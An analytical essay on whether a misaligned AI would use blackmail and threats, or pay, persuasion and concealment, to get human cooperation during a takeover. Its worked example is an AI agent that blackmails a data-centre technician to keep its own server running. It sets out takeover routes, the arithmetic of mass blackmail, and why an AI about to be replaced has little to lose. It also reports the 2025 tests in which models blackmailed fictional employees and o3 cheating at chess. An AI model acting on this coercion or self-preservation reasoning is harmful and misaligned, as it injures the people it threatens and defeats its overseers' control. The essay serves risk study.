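# Coercion, blackmail and threats as ways for AI to compel human cooperation

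## What coercion is and how it differs from pay and persuasion

Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Philosophers, lawyers and military strategists have long studied how states and criminals use it. It now also matters to people who study the risks of advanced AI. Some of them expect that a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could try to gain decisive control over human affairs against human wishes, an outcome they call AI takeover. Such a system would need physical tasks done that it could not do itself. It could get people to do them by paying them, persuading them with arguments, lying to them or threatening them.

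### Why an AI would need people

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, imagines a large population of AI systems with roughly human abilities working together against humanity. If people realised what was happening, they could shut down the few places that house most of the servers, so the AIs would want sites of their own. Human allies could rent the servers and buy the property, and the authorities might have great trouble spotting a site that officially belonged to people. Karnofsky's list of ways to recruit such allies includes manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. Threats might also win over a few key people, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. Karnofsky also describes a route without human allies, in which AIs break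 into their own company's servers and make it look as if they are working normally, but somebody would still have to keep the machines powered and repaired.

Forecasters disagree about how long that dependence will last. Ajeya Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could go on copying itself if every human died, with robots to mine the quartz, make the chips and repair the power stations. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years. Before then, AIs might manipulate or coerce people into building what they lack, and they might control the world while still relying on people for some physical jobs. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, gave a median estimate of fifty years. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough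 to do the work that millions of robots couldn't. Lee thought at least millions would be needed, because when a machine fails at a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. The number matters for coercion because an AI might conceivably blackmail a few thousand people one at a time, but it would have to pay a workforce of millions or rule it more or less as a state does.

At first, an AI would need much smaller things, such as a signature on a lease, someone to take in a delivery, or someone to leave a machine plugged in. AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as email or code with little step-by-step direction, already hire people for errands. In February 2026, Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* described a start-up, RentAHuman, with more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent helping to run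 a convention noticed the beer was low and paid a person to bring more. The work may be harder to get than the ads suggest. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes how a reporter tried it and earned nothing.

### Four approaches to one technician

Suppose a company tells a technician at one of its data centres to switch off a server on Friday. A misaligned AI agent runs on that server. It can read the company's email, and it needs her to leave the server on.

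The AI could pay the technician $2,000 to leave the server alone, but it would first have to earn or steal the money, and investigators could trace the transfer. The technician would then know that somebody values the server, though not necessarily that it is an AI, and she may ask for more next time. Taking a bribe would also give her a reason to keep quiet, and the AI could later use it to blackmail her. The sincere promises Karnofsky describes are a kind of pay, delivered after the takeover. They require no money now, but the helper has to learn a good deal about the plan.

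Honest persuasion takes little money, but it requires the AI to disclose its reasons. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines rational persuasion as an appeal to reason and argument, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that it relies on transparent goals. The AI might point out, truthfully, that the server holds three weeks of calculations that nobody has backed up. If the technician agrees, she knows who asked and why, and she bears no grudge. If she doesn't agree, she can repeat the whole conversation to her manager. An AI whose real reason is takeover can hardly tell a stranger that. It may instead give a true but minor reason, which is close to deceiving her.

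Outright deception would be a forged email from the manager postponing the job for a month. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents steer one another, describes deception as feeding false information into the factual premises of a decision. According to the paper, this requires working out what the target cannot check and keeping the story consistent. The AI would have to do both here, and it would risk the technician mentioning the delay to her manager. Until then, she would think she was doing her job and would not know that anything was wrong.

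In the blackmail version, the AI has found an old email showing that the technician once sold some used drives the company had told her to destroy. It threatens to show her employer the email unless she keeps the server on past Friday. *Inter-Agent Influence* describes coercion as working through incentives, since the threatener attaches a penalty to one of the target's options. This takes no money, only the effort of finding the secret. But whether or not she obeys, the technician now knows that she has an enemy who has read the company's mail and needs that particular server. Unlike a lie, which gives the AI away when it fails, a threat reveals that a threatener exists even when it works.

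Real attempts would mix these. *Inter-Agent Influence* suggests that a threat may work better with a justification that helps the target excuse her compliance, and that lies can support a threat by making it seem that she has no way out. Philosophers also disagree about some of the borders between kinds of influence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats manipulation and exploitation as further kinds, and notes a dispute over whether deception is a form of manipulation or manipulation is a form of deception.

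### Threats, offers and the baseline

In both the bribe and the blackmail message, the AI says it will do one thing if, and only if, the technician does another, so their logical form doesn't show which is the threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Coercion* illustrates this with "Your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a company that sells a life-saving drug.

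Most modern accounts start from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the encyclopedia's simplified version, P coerces Q when six things hold:

- P aims to keep Q from doing some action.
- P communicates a claim to Q.
- The claim indicates that, if Q does the action, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to Q than not doing it.
- Q finds the claim credible.
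- Q does not do the action.
- Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

If the technician switches off the server anyway, or leaves it on because she forgot the date and not because of the threat, then on Nozick's account there was only an attempt at coercion. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that most theorists agree, while others treat coercion as a technique that may or may not succeed. On the majority view, the 2025 tests in which AI models blackmailed fictional executives showed attempts at coercion.

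Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A proposal is a threat if the outcome that the target likes less would leave her worse off than the baseline. If she turns down the $2,000, she is no worse off than before, so the proposal is an offer. If she defies the blackmailer, her employer gets an email that it would not otherwise have seen, which leaves her worse off than the baseline, so the message is a threat.

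"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings at all. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the proposal is a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts another of Nozick's cases, in which the same rule selects what usually happens. A drug supplier will sell an addict the usual $20 dose only if the addict also does something disagreeable. Morality may require that the supplier sell nothing, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so the new condition is a threat.

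The technician could end up in the addict's position, because pay can become leverage even if the AI knows no secrets about her. Say the AI has paid her every month for half a year and she now relies on that income for her rent. If it then says the payments will stop unless she leaves the server on, she will probably take that as a threat.

Preferences cannot settle every case, though. Michael Gorr proposed that they should, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so a power company that cuts off non-payers would count as coercing them. Blackmail is also a problem for the moral baseline, because telling an employer about stolen drives is lawful and arguably right, and the technician is not entitled to have the theft kept secret. Kiener describes theorists who respond by calling a threat illegitimate when it ties a legitimate act to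 an unrelated demand. They are asking whether someone has been wronged. The expected baseline is more useful for predicting what the technician will do on Friday, because she will respond to the difference between her life now and her life after the email arrives.

### The parts of a threat

A threat has a demand (leave the server on), a punishment (the email goes to her employer) and some leverage, which is whatever the threatener holds that the target fears losing or having exposed. It also contains an assurance, usually unspoken, that the target will be spared if she complies. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that to use a power to hurt, the threatener has to know what the target treasures, and the target has to believe that she can avoid the harm by complying. If she expects the email to go out whatever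 she does, the threat gives her no reason to leave the server on. If she thinks complying could prevent it, she weighs how likely and how bad the punishment is against what she would lose by obeying.

Strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, and targets often resist because they expect to be punished even if they comply, according to Brown University's summary of *The Art of Coercion*, a 2025 book by the political scientist Reid Pauly. In the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly uses the term "assurance dilemma" for this problem, in which the steps that make a threat more severe and believable also make the coercer's promise to spare those who comply less believable. According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, the credibility of that promise depends on the coercer's power and reputation for restraint. An AI agent writing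 to a technician for the first time has no such reputation.

Extortion means demanding money or action under threat of any kind of harm. Blackmail is extortion in which the threatened harm is the release of damaging information. Statutes often define these terms differently. In England, the *Theft Act 1968* uses "blackmail" for any "unwarranted demand with menaces" made for gain or to cause loss, so demanding money under threat of arson qualifies. The Irish Statute Book's *Blackmail, extortion and demanding money with menaces* covers all three under one offence. The threat can also be a bluff. In *R v Lambert*, in the National Archives, a caller demanded money by falsely claiming that a man was tied up and would be hurt. The judges rejected the defence's argument that blackmail requires a plan or the ability to carry out the threat.

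### What the threat asks for, and who hears it

Schelling coined "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act, and kept "deterrence" for threats meant to stop someone from acting. *The Art of Commitment*, in *Arms and Influence*, explains why compellence is harder than deterrence. A driver can deter the next car by parking across the road and waiting. To make a parked car move, a driver has to come at it too fast to stop. Compellence also needs a deadline, a statement of how much is enough, and an assurance that a second demand will not follow the first. Schelling remarks that ordinary blackmailers have trouble giving that assurance.

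The demand on the technician is deterrent in form, because she only has to refrain from something. Each day that the server runs and her employer hears nothing confirms the assurance. If the AI had told her to install a second server or sign a lease, it would have been compelling her. Schelling also observed that yielding to a compellent threat looks more like submission than yielding to a deterrent one. The technician could pass off leaving a server on as forgetfulness, at least until her manager asks about it, but she couldn't explain a signed lease that way.

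The governments Schelling wrote about acted in front of an audience, so they could lose face by giving in. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, used to say that America had no vital interest in the island of Quemoy but could not let itself be forced to leave. A technician threatened in a private message has no audience, so she loses no face by complying. But a private threat can extract only what one person is able to do. A public threat, such as one to black out a city unless its government leaves a data centre alone, might extract far more, but it would reveal the threatener to everyone and make surrender visible. A public threat can also frighten people who don't make the decision. Schelling notes that the air raids of 1940 terrorised Londoners, but Churchill's government saw a few casualties as a cause of inefficiency and not as a reason to change policy.

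### Three views of how much it matters

One view is that threats would work well for an AI, because they need little money and can move people who would not respond to bribes or arguments. Another is that a capable AI would seldom use threats, since it can get the same help through pay, persuasion and concealment without making an enemy who knows that something is wrong. A third view is that the danger comes mainly from humans, who can use AI to blackmail and extort one another for their own ends.

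## The case that threats would win an AI human help

In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky emphasizes threats most when the targets are powerful. He lists blackmail as one of the ways an AI could recruit allies in general, but for political leaders and company heads he mentions only threats, and adds that winning these people over "would open up further strategies". He doesn't explain why threats would suit them. One likely reason is that the head of a large AI company has a position and a reputation to lose, and is already too rich for money to be a good incentive.

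### From a few people to a protected base

In one of Karnofsky's routes, the AIs fake normal work on their company's servers for long enough to recruit a few important allies. They then try to threaten and control people in positions of power, until they command substantial military resources. They use these to set up an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories, make money, buy more computing power and recruit more people. Eventually the base has enough weapons and human allies that governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many fairly small countries today. Outsiders might see that the AIs want autonomy and have done some unethical things, but still disagree about how dangerous they are.

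Along this route, the AIs would move from private compellence, such as blackmailing a minister into signing an order, to public deterrence, such as warning armies to stay away from their base. Schelling argued that deterrence is easier than compellence, so the AIs would have to succeed at the harder task only a few times, with a few people. To deter a state, they might threaten mass harm, for example with the bioweapons listed in the summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*.

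The private stage works only if an organisation keeps obeying a leader whom someone else controls. Kokotajlo (2020), *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay on how small European forces conquered large societies, describes precedents for this. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, took the Aztec emperor hostage in the palace and ruled the capital through him. Francisco Pizarro, with 168 soldiers, ambushed the Inca emperor and for months used him to stay alive and give orders to the Incas. Kokotajlo thinks the Inca forces nearby may have held back for fear of risking the emperor's life. Local people also believed that he would be safe as long as they cooperated, but the Spaniards killed both emperors.

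The hostages bought the Spaniards time but did not win the wars. People in the Aztec capital began to rebel while Cortés's men still held the emperor, and Cortés took the city the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Kokotajlo, who notes that he is not a historian, credits the conquests to technology and to skill in strategy and diplomacy. Everyone also knew who held the emperor, which is an important difference from blackmail by an AI. A minister under secret blackmail would have to give strange orders and could not tell the staff why, but the staff would not know that there was anything to rebel against.

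Karnofsky also considers a world in which people run very few human-level AIs. A single AI could then break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a handful of people and have them rent more machines. The operation might look like a small trading firm to an outsider. This scenario probably suits coercion best, because the AI needs only a few helpers and their work is ordinary.

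### Coercion in other accounts of takeover

The idea is older than Karnofsky's essay. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked readers of an online forum how an AI might get from a networked computer to control of physical resources. Its post, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, quotes a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute. In the story, an AI designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and finds at least one person who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into mixing the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a primitive machine, which the AI uses to build better ones, and it then has little further need for the helper. Yudkowsky treats the three methods as interchangeable, as long as one of them works on somebody.

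The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known book on how an AI might take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of its sixth chapter, lists six abilities that would help, including hacking, making money and social manipulation, which an AI would use to gain support and escape human control. Social manipulation could include threats, but the summary doesn't mention them, and in the scenario it outlines the AI pretends to be nice until it is ready to act openly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The introduction to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* covers how hard it would be to contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs, and the technologies they might develop. The sooner such technologies came, the less time an AI would spend depending on people it had to threaten.

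In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cites laboratory tests in which models blackmailed fictional employees as evidence that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control. He uses the tests to argue that an AI might turn against people, but says little about how it would then get their help.

The fullest statement about coercion itself is a short passage in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, which deals with what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. They expect that threats could target people directly, for instance by revealing private information that AI surveillance tools had extracted, or target the AI systems that work for people, for instance by hacking one to limit its resources. Targeting those systems would give a threatener leverage over somebody who has no secrets but can't do their job without an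 AI assistant. If AI gets better at attacking computer systems and defences don't keep up, Hammond and colleagues think this kind of conflict could take fewer resources and become more widespread, and perhaps harder to detect. They add in a footnote that an AI able to bind itself to a course of action could use that ability to make threats or to defend itself against them, much as some governments refuse to negotiate with terrorists.

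*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sets aside the problem of misaligned AI, though. The threatener in its passage could be an AI agent doing exactly what its user wants, so the passage supports this case no better than it supports the view that the danger comes from people. None of these writers argues that threats would be an AI's best way of getting help. Karnofsky comes closest, with the remark about leaders and company heads, but says only that threats "might" work. The strong version of the case has to be put together from several arguments, some of them about ordinary AI agents rather than takeover.

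### Secrets that come with the job

An AI agent that sorts a company's email may come across a secret as it works, whereas a human blackmailer usually has to look for one. Vincent James Hooper, who blogs at the Times of Israel, asks readers to imagine an AI that manages corporate emails or health records and learns that its operators may replace it. He argues that the AI would then have both the means and an incentive to coerce them. The data centre technician is in roughly the same position as those operators, since the AI that needs her server also reads her mail.

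Blackmail only works if somebody has given the misaligned AI access to private data, the AI can use that data for its own purposes without a monitor noticing, and the data contains something damaging about the right person. Email archives are full of embarrassing material, but an AI that needs one particular server kept running can't just target whoever has the worst secret. If the technician who maintains that server has never sold a used drive or done anything else she'd want to hide, the AI has to look for leverage over her manager or threaten something other than exposure.

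### Many targets at almost no cost

Blackmail is a lot of work for people. They have to read the victim's messages, figure out what he fears, write to him and answer when he stalls. AI could greatly reduce that work. Mind Matters (2026), an online magazine about AI, compares the prospect to "Shut Up and Dance", a 2016 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. In the episode, a teenager installs what he thinks is security software, and it lets strangers switch on his webcam. They then run the whole blackmail scheme through text messages, which an AI agent can send.

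Karnofsky's essay allows a rough estimate of how much labour AIs could put into blackmail. It assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computers that trained the system could then run some 300 million copies for a year (10^16 seconds of work in total). If one copy in a thousand worked on blackmail and spent a week on each target, they could write individual threats to about 15 million people that year. The inputs are guesses about a system arriving around 2036, and the AIs would first have to get control of the machines. Amodei expects copies to work 10 to 100 times faster than people, but notes that the response time of the outside world may slow them down. Blackmail could be slowed in this way because the AI would have to wait for each victim to reply.

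Threatening many people helps an AI most when any of them could do what it needs. Suppose it needs someone to accept a parcel, and only one person in a hundred would give in to a threat. A single threat would almost certainly fail, but if the AI threatens 500 people, it can expect about five helpers and has a more than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one. Yudkowsky's story describes this situation, since anyone with an internet connection will do. An AI that needs a particular person, such as a company's chief executive or the technician about to switch off a server, can put more effort into each threat, but it can't try someone else if that person refuses.

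The same arithmetic applies to people who report the threat. If one in ten of the 500 did so, the AI would have its five helpers and about fifty complaints. An ordinary extortionist can often tolerate that, because most complaints lose him only the victim who made them. But a single complaint that somebody takes seriously may be enough to stop an AI that is hiding an attempt at takeover. The argument from scale therefore works only if threats are easy to send and failed ones do the AI little harm, either because people keep quiet or because investigators blame a human criminal.

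### A threatener with no body

Amodei argues that an AI could take control despite having no body, which skeptics often raise as an objection. He says it could take over existing robots, and that it might not need a physical presence anyway, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. An employee who gets emailed instructions from head office seldom asks to see who wrote them. Coercion can work the same way, since the victim needs only to receive the message and believe it.

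Lacking a body may even help an AI blackmail people. A victim can threaten a human blackmailer with prison, but police cannot arrest software, and if copies of the AI are running in several places, switching off one won't stop the rest. Someone who would stand up to a human blackmailer might therefore see no point in going to the police.

But an AI does have things to lose, because until it has a protected base, people can shut down the servers it runs on. The argument therefore holds only if the AI has copies out of the victim's reach, or if the victim doesn't know what is threatening her. The argument is weakest against the people an AI would most want to coerce, because they tend to be the ones who can switch it off. The technician can turn off the server running the AI that is blackmailing her without going to the police, though another copy that has the old email can still send it to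 her employer.

### Helpers who need not agree

An AI that recruits by honest argument has to find people who would welcome its plans, or at least tolerate them, and there may not be many. A threat works on people who would hate the plan, and the AI doesn't have to tell them what the plan is. The person who mixes the vials in Yudkowsky's story needs instructions and a reason to follow them, and fear of exposure could be reason enough.

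Bribes and lies have the same advantage. Threats add something only if there are useful people whom the AI can't bribe or fool but can frighten. These might include a rich executive who checks every instruction by telephone, or a technician who refuses bribes but is afraid of losing her job. The AI must also be able to use help from someone who wishes it harm. That is easy enough when the task is to leave a machine running, since the AI can tell from moment to moment whether the person has obeyed. Karnofsky's leaders and company heads would have to persuade colleagues and explain away odd decisions for months, and an AI would find it much harder to tell whether they were really trying.

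## The case that pay, persuasion and concealment work better

Someone who is glad to help needs less watching than someone who obeys out of fear, and a capable AI might find plenty of willing helpers. Most of the arguments that support this view come from discussions of whether an AI would attempt a takeover at all, rather than how it would treat one technician. The reasoning carries over fairly well, because in both cases the AI has to choose between force and an easier method.

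### Getting rich instead

Katja Grace (2024), in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, doubts that an AI with unusual aims would hide them until it could take over the world, as AI safety researchers often assume. An AI too weak to take over, but cleverer and more persistent than most people, could promote its values by writing essays, making videos or raising them in the conversations it already has with millions of users. For example, if it wanted the world to have more red vertical stripes near the letter X, it could design a flag with that pattern and attach it to a cause likely to spread. Grace thinks that taking over 1 per cent of the world might get an AI something like 1 per cent of the future, so it has no special reason to gamble on getting everything. Grace presents this as a passing thought rather than a worked-out position.

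One reader replied that the post didn't go far enough. People already "take over" small fractions of the world by earning money and buying property, and more skilled people usually earn more. The reader saw no level of skill above which theft pays better than trade, so a very capable AI might simply become extremely rich. Similar comments elsewhere say that a rich AI would want strong property laws, since other AIs could steal from it too.

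The comparison is easier to see in symbols. Let *W* be what control of everything is worth to the AI, *s* the share of *W* it could get lawfully, and *p* the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds. Fighting costs *F*, trading costs *T*, and a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing. A takeover attempt is then the better choice only if

*pW* − *F* > *sW* − *T*, or equivalently (*p* − *s*)*W* > *F* − *T*.

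An AI that could earn 1 per cent of the world's wealth but has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing all of it would expect to gain less by force, so force makes sense only if it costs less than trade. As the AI gets stronger, its chance of winning rises, but the share it could earn probably rises too. AIs that could earn 99.999 per cent of the world's wealth would gain only the last 0.001 per cent from a certain victory, which might not cover the cost of the fight. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on takeover being easy. Without that assumption, an AI faces more complicated trade-offs.

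A similar calculation applies to the technician and her server. Suppose a $2,000 bribe and a blackmail message are equally likely to work, and the message costs nothing to send. Let *L* be the amount the AI loses if someone discovers it, and *d* the extra chance of discovery from using a threat instead of a bribe. The threat is cheaper only if *dL* is less than $2,000. If *d* is one percentage point, an AI with more than $200,000 to lose would do better to pay the bribe. Nobody knows the true value of *d*, but *L* is large for an AI that has grown rich by trading.

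Several readers objected to the trade argument. One pointed out that an AI able to turn the planet's raw matter into computers would gain far more than people's property by defeating them. Another thought that people with even a tiny share of the world's resources could cause trouble later. These objections mostly concern AIs so powerful that they would have no use for a technician.

A more basic problem for an early AI is keeping what it earns. Its wages go to the company that runs it, and even if it worked for itself, other companies could train competitors to undercut it. Developers would also try to train away any odd motives they noticed. One reply to Grace argues that this would leave misaligned AIs with either almost no power or a great deal of it, because people would correct the ones in between. An AI that openly traded for its own ends would fall in between, so a misaligned AI has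 a reason to hide what it wants.

### Looking harmless

Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical AI that hides its aims. A company, Magma, trains a model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks and rewards it when human evaluators approve of the results. Alex understands that it is a model in training and that its evaluators make mistakes. It gets the most reward by always appearing safe while deceiving people wherever they won't notice. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research, and people understand less and less of what the copies are doing. Alex keeps appearing safe while it gains power, and attempts a takeover once it expects to win.

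Cotra expects that if Alex moves too early and Magma stops it, Magma will give Alex a large negative reward. That would probably make Alex more patient and harder to catch. Similarly, an AI punished for a clumsy blackmail threat might learn to wait for a better moment.

Threats appear in Cotra's story, but only late. Once Alex is deployed, one way it can get more reward is to threaten or coerce the people who give it. By then those people have lost much of their control, so exposure would harm Alex less. The story assumes that Magma pushes to develop AI quickly, that this kind of training is enough to produce a very powerful system, and that the company takes only basic precautions. Cotra chose these assumptions to simplify the argument and expects the real path to be slower and messier.

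AIs may also gain power because people give it to them. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven accounts of how AIs might end up making the most important decisions. In one, AI systems gradually take on law enforcement, logistics and the running of companies while pursuing crude targets such as fewer reported crimes. They never seize control, and there is no single point of no return. In another, the systems obey because disobedience would get them shut down. They act against people only when a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack has left society vulnerable.

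An AI in either position would have little reason to blackmail a technician, because the company would want to keep its server on anyway. Clarke and Martin do discuss blackmail in a faster scenario, where a single system suddenly becomes superintelligent, but with the AI as the possible victim, because somebody might be able to threaten its objective early in its development.

These stories about what a patient AI would do are hard to test because such an AI would look much like a harmless one. They also assume that people would leave the AI in place long enough for it to benefit from waiting.

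### How well AI already persuades

A patient AI may still need somebody to sign a lease or take in a delivery, and it might be able to persuade them to do it. The best evidence comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

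The AIs moved people's ratings by about 13 points compared with the control group. Ordinary people recruited online moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare. Forty-three of the debaters then came back for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. Afterwards they moved ratings by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

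The AIs seem to have won mainly by saying more. They replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AIs to roughly human speed and length, they only tied with the coached debaters. People's views shifted more when a persuader made more checkable claims, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

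The fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they found no lasting effect on donations. The fading matters less if the AI needs something done only once, since the technician has to stay convinced only until Friday. A minister who had to keep issuing helpful orders for months would need persuading repeatedly. The technician also has much more at stake than the participants,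 since she could lose her job, while someone giving away part of a £1 windfall risks nothing.

Covert persuasion, which an AI that wanted to stay hidden might prefer, seems to work much less well than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject,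 which may explain part of the gap.

This result counts against slow, hidden influence more than against persuasion in general. An AI could argue openly for leaving the server on without saying why it cared. It is less clear whether the AI would also need to hide that it was trying to persuade her. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people about the attempt did not detectably weaken an AI's effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which covered 60 British policy issues, found that disclosure made AI less persuasive.

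The AI's arguments wouldn't have to be true, either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI models could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase, though, so a manager who explained what was going on might undo the AI's persuasion.

An AI might not need tricks. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interests as well as your own, then show them the evidence. AIs could become far better than humans at finding such bargains. An AI that reads a company's email might notice that a technician wants Friday off and that her manager would be happy for her to do Friday's job on Monday. It could then suggest the change, which combines persuasion with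 trade and leaves nobody with a reason to complain.

There is much less evidence of AI changing minds outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence that AI's success in persuasion studies has carried over to the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, guesses that AI is overall more persuasive than an ordinary person but less persuasive than an ordinary professional. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to experiments in contrived settings, but also describes a covert study on Reddit in which an AI was better at changing minds than about 98 per cent of users. The AI sometimes lied about who it was, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor.

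Attention may explain some of the difference between experiments and ordinary life. Hackenburg's participants were paid to spend 15 minutes in conversation, whereas most people delete long messages from strangers. They would read a message that opened with their worst secret.

### When the AI is about to be replaced

Trade and patience only make sense for an AI that expects to be around later. If its developer plans to replace it next week, it has no time to get rich or to wait. Retraining could be just as bad for its present aims, because the retrained system might no longer pursue them. Looking harmless wouldn't necessarily save it, since companies also retire well-behaved models when better ones arrive.

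An AI in this position has a much smaller *L*. An AI that would lose $10 million if discovered should pay the technician her $2,000, because even a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of discovery would cost it $100,000 on average. But an AI that will be gone on Friday whatever it does has almost nothing to lose and probably doesn't have $2,000. If it has already found the technician's old email about the stolen drives, it can send a threat in seconds.

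The AI may still have quicker options that don't involve threats. The conversations in Hackenburg's first three experiments took about 14 minutes, and forging an email to postpone the job would take less time. A threat becomes more attractive once these options have failed, for instance if the technician has rung her manager to check the email, or the person in charge has made up their mind and stopped listening.

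The AI may also care about more than its own survival. If other copies of it are running, or if it expects later models to share its aims, a discovered threat could lead the developer to retrain them all. An AI with no copies and no like-minded successors would have less reason to avoid making threats. But even a successful threat would gain it only a delay, which it would have to use to copy itself somewhere safer.

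## The case that the danger is people using AI to coerce

Suppose the technician reports the message about the stolen drives. The police might trace it to an AI trying to keep its own server running, but someone who thinks people are the main danger would expect them to find a colleague with a grudge, or a stranger who broke into the company's mail and had a chatbot search it for secrets. Even if nobody had told the AI to threaten her, that person would ask who let it read the company's mail and who told it to keep the server on.

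Automated threats that take little effort to make would help a human criminal as much as a misaligned AI. The criminal also has a bank account, an obvious motive and much less to fear than the AI if a victim goes to the police.

Few of the writers on this side discuss criminals at length, though. Most attack the idea of "rogue AI", and several mention the 2025 tests in which models blackmailed fictional employees. They argue that such tests are poor evidence of what AI systems would do unprompted, and that talk of rogue machines takes too much blame away from the people who build and run them.

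### Apes, actors and blackmail tests

The most thorough criticism of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with earlier attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimp, Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that another chimp, Nim, would one day interpret for his wild relatives. But Terrace recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers, analysed the signs statistically, and found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. Nim might simply have learned that he got food or tickles sooner if he signed for them, in almost any order.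 The field lost its funding after Terrace published his findings.

Summerfield and colleagues think the blackmail test has a similar weakness. The researchers who ran it cast a model as a company's assistant, gave it a goal, and let it learn from an email that an employee who might block that goal was having an affair. By their own account, they also closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The script may have worked like the trainers' cues. The test showed that the model could produce blackmail, but not how often an agent in an ordinary office would do so.

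To work out what causes a behaviour, researchers need a baseline to compare it with, and perfect behaviour is a poor one because models make random mistakes. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating, but the study also counted as hacking some unexpected moves that may just have been bad ones.

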